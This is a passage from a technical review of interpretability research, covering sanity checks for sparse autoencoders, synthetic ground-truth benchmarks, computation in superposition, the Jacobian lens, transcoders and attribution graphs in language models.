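Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version trained the decoder directions but kept their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or above. The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

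The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

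The soft-frozen version is only a partly random control, because training can still put a great deal of information into each latent. A direction may move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is its starting value and *u* is any unit vector perpendicular to *r*. Its cosine similarity with *u* is then 0.6, while two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter control, and it did worse than the trained SAE on two measures. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, compared with 0.73. But it equalled the trained SAE on sparse probing in at least one setting, with a score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

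### Tests with known units

Researchers can test directly whether an SAE finds the true features by using artificial data, for which they choose the directions themselves. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, yet they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

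This was a hard test, because reading one feature along its direction picks up interference of about √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example of 40 active features in 4,000 dimensions. TopK still succeeded when the features were equally common, so in that case the data contained enough information to recover the directions. The other SAEs failed because of how they were trained.

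*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic data. Its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions have different frequencies, and some are correlated or form hierarchies, so that a "dog" feature can occur only with an "animal" feature. The study trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well each latent detected its closest feature, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

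Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, despite reconstructing the data relatively poorly. Linear probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, since the linear representation hypothesis is true of these data by construction. The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair, because SAEs get no labels and an SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features a separate latent. The researchers deliberately kept the dictionary small because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features.

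In the most recent test, from October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at any position. The block's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight vectors from a known list, as sparse dictionary learning assumes. The researchers then trained an SAE on this output with 8,192 latents, eight of them active, so a small dictionary can't explain any failure.

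On average, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with a neuron's true output vector. The best of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would average about 0.24. A transcoder, a sparse network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, reached 0.709. It also did better at other sparsity levels and when both methods used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training.

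The SAE could have represented the correct answer exactly but did not learn it. Predicting the block's output from its input evidently ruled out some wrong answers that reconstruction allows. The model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers forced its neurons to be sparse. The result shows that an SAE can miss units that exist, but it does not show that ordinary language models contain such units.

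### What reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary leaves part of the activation vector unexplained. The GPT-2 SAEs from the stitching experiment show how this changes with size:

| Latents | Average active latents | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

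The first fourfold increase in size reduced the error by 31%, the next by 23% and the one after that by 17%. The largest SAE had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but still had 42% as much error. Some of the missing information consists of features that a larger dictionary would find, such as "make sure". The rest of the error could come from features too rare to be worth a latent, inaccurate directions and strengths, or structure that is not a sparse sum. The total error does not measure these separately.

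Lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean that a dictionary has found more features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. On the SynthSAEBench data, they had the lowest error of all the SAEs but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, which increased interference, these SAEs explained even more of the variance, but their latents matched the features less well. The SAEs had used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

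### Missed units or no units

Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning can recover the true directions under certain conditions, a property called identifiability. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) explain in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the classical proofs typically assume that features are active independently of one another and that their directions overlap little. Language constantly violates the first assumption. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, and a dog is always an animal. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also requires features to occur in enough combinations. Even where a unique answer exists, training may not reach it, because the loss has many local minima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to these minima.

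The evidence therefore best supports the view that sparse dictionary learning misses units that exist. It missed units on artificial data and in the sparse transformer, where the researchers knew the true units, and absorption is one way this happens. These results don't show that an ordinary language model has canonical units.

The evidence against a definite set of units is that some features form curves, each run divides crowded subspaces differently, and some latents break down into parts. This counts mainly against the idea that every unit is a single direction, since a network could still have a definite set of units if some were planes or curves. In the GPT-2 experiment, about half of the TopK latents reappeared in nearly every run and accounted for most of the reconstruction, which would be surprising if the division into latents were entirely arbitrary.

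Existing tests can't settle the question for language models. Random controls pass several standard tests, and comparing runs with different seeds can't detect an error that every run makes. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

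On this view, a latent that detects some property well is useful whether or not it is an atom. But researchers who take this view give up the hope of listing all of a model's features, which some wanted to do so they could verify claims such as "this model will never lie". An incomplete dictionary can help researchers find a feature related to lying, but failing to find one would not show that the model has none.

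## Features of the data and features the network uses

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, its latents could describe patterns that no later layer uses. In January 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq of Apollo Research argued that this is likely whenever researchers decompose one layer's activation vectors in isolation, because doing so leaves out what the rest of the network does with them.

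They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of the stored vectors. One way to look for them is to find the shortest description of those vectors, measured in bits. Features of the model are the units in which the network's computation is organised. To look for those, we would draw a causal graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another, and choose the features that make the graph simplest. Ideally the graph would have few edges and divide into separate modules that do different things.

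The two definitions can give different features for the same layer. In the coloured shapes example, treating the four objects as features gives the sparser dictionary, but if the network outputs colour and shape separately, treating the properties as features gives the simpler graph.

### Curves that the network ignores or divides differently

One of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples is the network described earlier, which does not use the fact that its two inputs lie on a curve. If the curve is a circle, the shortest description of a stored vector is a single number, the angle. The network never computes the angle, so adding it to the causal graph only makes the graph more complicated.

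Real data contain far more such relationships than a finite network can learn to use, but the unused ones can still show up in its activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully explaining a network's activations can be much harder than explaining what the network does. They also report that the latents an SAE finds depend heavily on the SAE's training dataset, even though the network's weights stay the same.

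In another example the network does use the curve but divides it differently from the SAE, and the stored vectors alone do not show where the network's divisions lie. Suppose a curve in ten dimensions encodes positions 1 to 1,000 in a text. (SAEs trained on the first layer of GPT-2 do find a curve for position.) An SAE might cover the curve with 500 evenly spaced latents, each covering two positions. Later layers might work with only 100 directions, packed more densely where precision matters, with one for each of the first 50 positions and the other 50 covering 19 positions each. The SAE then merges early positions that the network keeps apart, and splits each of the network's 19-position units into nine or ten latents.

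### Ten neurons that compute a square

Chughtai and Bushnaq also consider an MLP block that receives a number *x* and approximates *x*² with ten ReLU neurons. One way to do this uses five neurons for positive inputs and five for negative ones:

ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), …, ReLU(x − 4)

ReLU(−x), ReLU(−x − 1), …, ReLU(−x − 4)

The next matrix multiplies these ten values by *w* = (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2) and adds the results. The output is exact for whole numbers from −5 to 5 and at most 0.25 too high in between.

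| x | First five neurons | Last five neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
| −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6.5 |

The rest of the network uses only the hidden vector's component along *w*, so changing the vector along any of the nine directions orthogonal to *w* would not affect the output. But *w* does not stand out in the hidden vectors themselves. The vectors for 3 and −3 are orthogonal to each other, even though they lead to the same output, and only 17% of the squared length of each lies along *w*. An SAE has to reconstruct both vectors, so it would probably learn latents for ranges of positive and negative inputs and none for *x*². People could easily describe those latents and would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

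In a network this small, a researcher can read *w* from the weights. Readers of the post also pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden vector, which measures how much the output changes for a small change in each neuron, is always a multiple of *w*. Both methods use information from outside the activations.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The useful direction is much harder to find when many functions share the same neurons. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine an MLP block with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions and writes the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. Each function needs ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace, these subspaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. An SAE would find many directions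 that seem to relate to particular tasks, because they lie roughly within the right subspaces, but these directions would have very complicated connections to the next layer.

A layer can share its neurons in this way if only a few functions are active on any input. *Circuits in Superposition*, also from Apollo Research, describes how to pack many small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Its calculation of how errors grow over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction:

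1. Assign each neuron of a small circuit to a set of *S* neurons in the large network, so that sets from different circuits have at most one neuron in common.
2. Give every neuron in the set the input weights of the small circuit's neuron, so that they all compute the same value. A shared neuron receives the sum of the weights from all its circuits.
3. Recover the value by averaging over the set.

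If *S* is 10 and another active circuit adds 1 to the value of a shared neuron, the average is off by only 0.1. There can also be many more sets than neurons. Each pair of neurons can appear in only one set, and a set of *S* neurons contains *S*(*S* − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer of *D* neurons can have at most *D*(*D* − 1)/(*S*(*S* − 1)) sets. For 100 neurons in sets of five, the limit is 495.

Noise imposes a stricter limit. A stored feature causes no interference while it is absent, but a circuit's weights remain in the network even when the circuit is inactive. Active circuits leak small values into inactive ones, whose weights can carry the leak back to the active ones in the next layer. The construction therefore requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs, as a ReLU neuron with a negative bias does. Let each of *T* circuits have *d* neurons per layer, and let *z* of them be active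 at once. Leaving out constants, the typical error relative to the signal is then

√(zT) × d/D

For 80,000 circuits of ten neurons each in a layer of 40,000 neurons, this is 0.07 when one circuit is active and 0.32 when twenty are. If every circuit has to be accurate on every input, the layer can fit about *D*²/(*z*²*d*²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with *D*.

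*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of inputs, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and Mendel, 2024) shows how to add error-correcting layers so that a deep network of width *d* can carry out a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5.

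These results show what is possible, but it is less clear what trained networks do. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the Apollo construction with hand-coded weights, using circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs. The construction worked when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below about 0.004. Since circuits need to share neurons only if *T* is greater than *D*/*d*, the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit for sharing to help at that noise level. Large language models are wide enough, but most small test networks are not.

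The result can also look quite different when researchers train a network instead of setting its weights by hand. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network with one hidden layer that learned to compute the logical AND of pairs of inputs. Every neuron contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. Deeper networks may learn something closer to separate circuits, because leaks from one layer can return in the next, which cannot happen with a single layer.

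### Can researchers consult later layers afterwards?

Several readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post replied that a dictionary can be very useful even if the network uses different features. If a dictionary has latents for red squares and red circles, adding their effects on later layers gives the effect of red. One reader would consider it a great success to know which human-understandable concepts a model represents, even without knowing how the model structures them. Studying a network at several levels of detail might be an advantage. Others pointed out that researchers can start with one layer and use later layers to check the result, for instance by changing a latent and observing how the output changes.

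Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that one could defend individual neurons in the same way. The neurons' values describe the activation vector exactly, and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The hard part is finding the right combinations. If that requires information from later layers, then decomposing one layer in isolation won't find the model's features. They accepted that their examples don't prove the approach hopeless.

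SAEs do not always learn combinations of properties. Suppose three colours and three shapes are active at once, and every colour is paired with every shape. Representing the properties separately takes six latents, while representing the pairs takes nine, so an SAE would tend to represent the properties separately even if the network used the pairs.

Such a dictionary can show what information a layer contains, but it is less reliable for predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs. Adding up the effects of red objects only works if the dictionary has a latent for every kind of red object, and an angle on a circle doesn't describe a point off the circle. Checking afterwards can't help with a direction such as *w* that the dictionary doesn't contain, which is a reason to use information about later layers in the search itself.

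### Dictionaries trained on the network's output

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but its training does not directly reward an accurate reconstruction. Researchers put the reconstruction *x̂* in place of *x*, let the network continue, and compare the predictions:

loss = KL(p, p̂) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here *p* is the network's normal probability for each possible next token, and *p̂* is the probability when the network runs on the reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical.

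In this method, a layer's information counts as used if losing it would change the network's final output on the training data. The SAE in the *x*² example therefore needs only one latent, whose strength is *w · h* for the hidden vector *h*, and does not have to distinguish 3 from −3.

End-to-end training does not solve the other problems. A dictionary of coloured objects leaves the output unchanged and is still sparser than a dictionary of properties. Short segments of the ignored curve can also reproduce the two input numbers closely enough to give the right output. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that other methods using several layers, including transcoders, have similar difficulties in their basic form. End-to-end training also lets the reconstruction produce the right output through different steps in the later layers. Researchers can discourage this by also penalising changes to later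 activation vectors.

Penalising the connections between latents comes closer to the idea of the simplest causal graph. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik trained dictionaries on both sides of a computation so that each output latent would depend on only a few input latents. The dictionaries preserved the language model's performance about as well as ordinary SAEs. The connections were sparser in trained language models than in versions with random weights, which is evidence that training produces some of this structure. Under this method, a latent's use is its effect on the next set of latents, whether or not that effect reaches the model's output.

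### Predicting which latents steer the model

Researchers can also keep an existing dictionary and use later layers to work out what its latents do. In May 2026 Anthropic reported preliminary work on latents that look alike but affect a model differently. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that both responded to the word "green" and directly promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on the answer.

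The two latents differed in their connections. For each one, the researchers ranked later latents by virtual weight, the strength of their direct connection to it. They adjusted these weights for how often the two latents are active together, because a strong connection that rarely operates has little effect on normal behaviour. Latent A connected mainly to latents for the numerical codes that represent colours on web pages. Latent B connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that latent A should matter for a different question, one about colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing latent A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

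They then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be that one. The score is 0 if the correct latent is always ranked first and 1 if it is always ranked last, and guessing averages 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each latent | Average rank |
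|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The passages and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The passages and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.355 would put the correct latent between second and third place, on average, in a group of five. Downstream connections therefore help, but the prediction is still poor, and ten groups are too few to tell how well it would work in general.

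A latent is useful in this sense if suppressing or strengthening it changes the answer to a particular prompt. This test can miss latents the model uses, because removing one may not change the answer if another carries the same information. The connections are also described using latents from the same dictionary, so if the dictionary has divided the network's features wrongly, the errors affect both ends of each connection.

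### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a method that looks for directions by their effect on what the model says, without training a dictionary. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each entry of one vector changes each entry of another. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

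J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the vector after the last layer at the same or a later position *t*′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying *J* by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream vector slightly in the direction for "nine" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "nine" at that position or a later one.

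The lens can reveal intermediate results that the model does not write down. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

As *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains, the Jacobian estimates what the model would output if it represented a concept slightly more strongly. Linear regression from an earlier layer to the final one would instead pick up anything that tends to accompany the concept, including associations the model has yet to compute. Effects at later positions also matter, because a concept may affect the output many tokens later. On reading "Michael Jordan", for example, a model looks up "basketball" before it is clear whether the sport will come up.

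The directions that the lens finds explain little of the variance in the activation vectors. When the researchers approximated each vector with a sum of about 25 lens directions, the sum never explained more than 10% of the variance. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part built from lens directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. Training an SAE to minimise reconstruction error does little to prioritise the lens part, because that part accounts for so little of the variance.

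But the lens also misses information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, it correctly used the past tense, yet "past" did not appear in the lens. It appeared when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. Removing the strongest lens directions reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. This definition counts a direction as in use only if the model is ready to put it into words, which excludes much of the routine processing of text.

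Averaging causes another kind of omission. In the network that computes *x*², the slope of the output with respect to the input is 6 at *x* = 3 and −6 at *x* = −3. If *x* and −*x* are equally common, the average slope is zero, and an averaged Jacobian would show *x* as having no effect on the output, even though the output depends only on *x*.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe this more generally. For a direction *v* of length 1, they write the strength of the averaged effect as a product:

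‖Jv‖ = a × ρ₁ × ρ₂

The factor *a* is the average size of the effect. The other two factors, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, lie between 0 and 1. *ρ*₁ is high if the effect stays similar from one later token position to the next, and *ρ*₂ is high if the effect is the same in different contexts. In the example with two inputs, *a* is 6 and *ρ*₂ is zero. The lens therefore favours directions with large, steady and consistent effects, such as the topic of a document. None of the three factors depends on how much variance a direction explains. In measurements on four open models, the top lens directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors, which supported the theory.

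The average can also be noisy. The original researchers found the results mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and could not tell whether the model or the lens was responsible. *R-Lens* changes how the gradients pass back through the network and gives clearer results in early layers, including some relevant concepts that the original lens misses, so the lens is responsible for at least part of the problem. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a further improvement that groups similar activation vectors, computes a Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

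The method may also work better on some models than others. *J-Lens*, a small replication attempt on GPT-2, did not find the expected advantage over the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier layer.

Since each direction belongs to a single token, the lens shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and concepts without a short name may not appear at all. The lens also lists concepts without showing how the model connects them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, it does not show which weights computed "eight" from the other two.

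## Circuits built from learned features

A dictionary describes what a layer represents. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how latents in one layer affect those in the next. In most recent work on circuits in language models, researchers therefore train dictionaries for many layers, then trace which latents cause which others to activate, all the way to the output. The latents become the nodes of the circuit, so any fault in a dictionary carries over into the circuit.

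### How the nodes determine the edges

As in Chan's example, when a network handles colour and shape separately, the coloured shapes need 4 edges with properties as nodes but 8 with objects. The gap widens quickly. For *k* attributes with *m* values each, and one later unit (a reader) for each attribute, the counts are

property nodes: mk

object nodes: k × mᵏ

With four attributes of ten values, that is 40 edges against 40,000.

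The opposite mistake is less serious. If the network has a separate output for every object, object nodes need 10,000 edges, one per object. Property nodes need 40,000, because each of the 40 values contributes to 1,000 objects. A tangled circuit can therefore result from badly chosen nodes rather than a complicated network.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents as nodes in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention block and MLP block and on the residual stream at every layer. Each SAE splits an activation vector into a reconstruction and an error:

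x = x̂ + ε

The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept them in the circuit as extra nodes so that the model still computed exactly what it had before.

To find out which nodes matter, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node *a* is the change in *m* when the model processes the first input but *a* takes the value it has on the second:

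IE = m(first input, with a = a₂) − m(first input)

Computing this separately for every latent would take too many runs. Attribution patching estimates it for all latents at once by multiplying the slope of *m* with respect to *a* by the change in *a*. The estimate can be wrong if the slope varies between the two values of *a*. For example, if *m* = ReLU(*a* − 1) and *a* goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope over several points between the two values. Of ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, seven have a slope of 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues used this method, which needs more computation, because attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold, then selected edges in a similar way.

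They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement, with sentences of four types:

| Structure | Text so far | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

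Two scores measure how well a circuit *C* accounts for the behaviour of the full model *M*. Let *m*(*C*) be the average of *m* when every node outside the circuit takes its average value, *m*(*M* \ *C*) the result when every node inside it does, and *m*(∅) the result when all nodes do. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the rest of the model. Faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. Completeness can reveal that a circuit leaves out a backup pathway. If two pathways can each produce the whole answer, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness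 is also 1 because the rest of the model still produces the answer.

Both scores measure only the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the scores are also highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the nodes.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance. When the nodes were instead the coordinates of the same activation vectors, it took about 1,500 to account for half of it. That comparison overstates the advantage of the latents. The coordinates of an MLP block's output are not its neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found circuits of actual neurons that were about as small as the latent circuits, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The error nodes also contributed to the performance, and removing those in the residual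 stream severely disrupted the model.

For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. This smaller circuit explained much less, with faithfulness falling to 0.21, but its structure still makes sense. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the boundary of the clause and carry the subject's number across it.

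Marks and colleagues also used the latents to edit a classifier. They had trained it to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised its accuracy on balanced data from 62% to 88.5% without any new labels.

### Getting through the MLP block

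Between an SAE before an MLP block and an SAE after it lies a whole layer of neurons, and one latent usually affects a great many of them. Researchers can estimate the influence of a latent with strength *z* on a later one with strength *z′* as

z × ∂z′/∂z

but the slope changes with the input, because the neurons are nonlinear, so no single number describes the connection.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent on one input. From this one connection, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve this, because the average doesn't show what happened on any one input.

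Their solution is to replace the MLP block with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the block's input *x* and learns to predict the block's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Like a neuron, each latent *i* has a read direction *eᵢ* (its row in *E*) and a write direction *dᵢ* (its column in *D*). Its direct contribution to a latent *j* in a later layer, at the same token position, is

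zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the strength of latent *i* depends on the network's input; the dot product is fixed. If the dot product is 0.5, latent *i* adds 1 to the input of latent *j* when latent *i* has a strength of 2, and 3 when it has a strength of 6. Contributions that pass through an attention head work similarly, but are also multiplied by the attention proportion.

The fixed factors can be informative without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one latent's read direction with the starting vector of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. They also examined 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. The simpler edges therefore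 did not seem to make the nodes less readable.

Transcoders for neighbouring layers often contain near-duplicates, which makes circuits long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to avoid this. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up what all the latents so far have written to it:

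ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Here *D*(1→ℓ) holds the directions that latents from layer 1 write at layer ℓ. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in layer 1.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used these transcoders to build a "replacement model", in which the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP block. They used up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Barez and colleagues still report a match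 of about 50% in their 2026 survey.

A model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain it well. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local version:

1. They run the original model and record its attention proportions and the numbers by which it rescales each residual stream vector.
2. They fix these at their recorded values in the replacement model.
3. They add an error term to each MLP output, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's prediction.

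The local version reproduces the original's output exactly by construction, no matter how poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence of the explanation's quality.

The second step makes the edges linear. With the attention proportions and the rescaling fixed, only additions and matrix multiplications lie between the point where one latent writes and the point where another reads. The edge from latent *s* to latent *t* is

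A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where *a*(*s*) is the strength of *s*, and *w*(*s*→*t*) adds up every path from one to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads. The input to each latent, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for possible output tokens, and for the error terms.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *N* is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

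B = N + N² + N³ + …

The term *N*² covers paths with two steps, *N*³ those with three, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the remaining edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They then group latents by hand if they do the same job on the prompt. For example, in a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

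### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the first, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals. The Texas latents and the capital-name latents together activate latents that promote "Austin". The second route is more direct.

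The researchers tested this in the original model by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals but hardly affected the Texas group. When the researchers suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model continued with something other than a capital.

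They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate intermediate result and that later layers use it to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence for individual edges, since the researchers changed whole groups of latents at once.

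Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. The intervention technique holds the layers before a chosen point at prescribed values, so certain effects inside that range have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

More systematic tests had mixed results. In the 18-layer model, the influence of one latent on another in the graph predicted the effect of ablating the first fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than single steps. Larger dictionaries did somewhat worse.

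Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Where the trail stops

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who reaches one can't trace the computation further back. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious code. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph did not show what led to the refusal.

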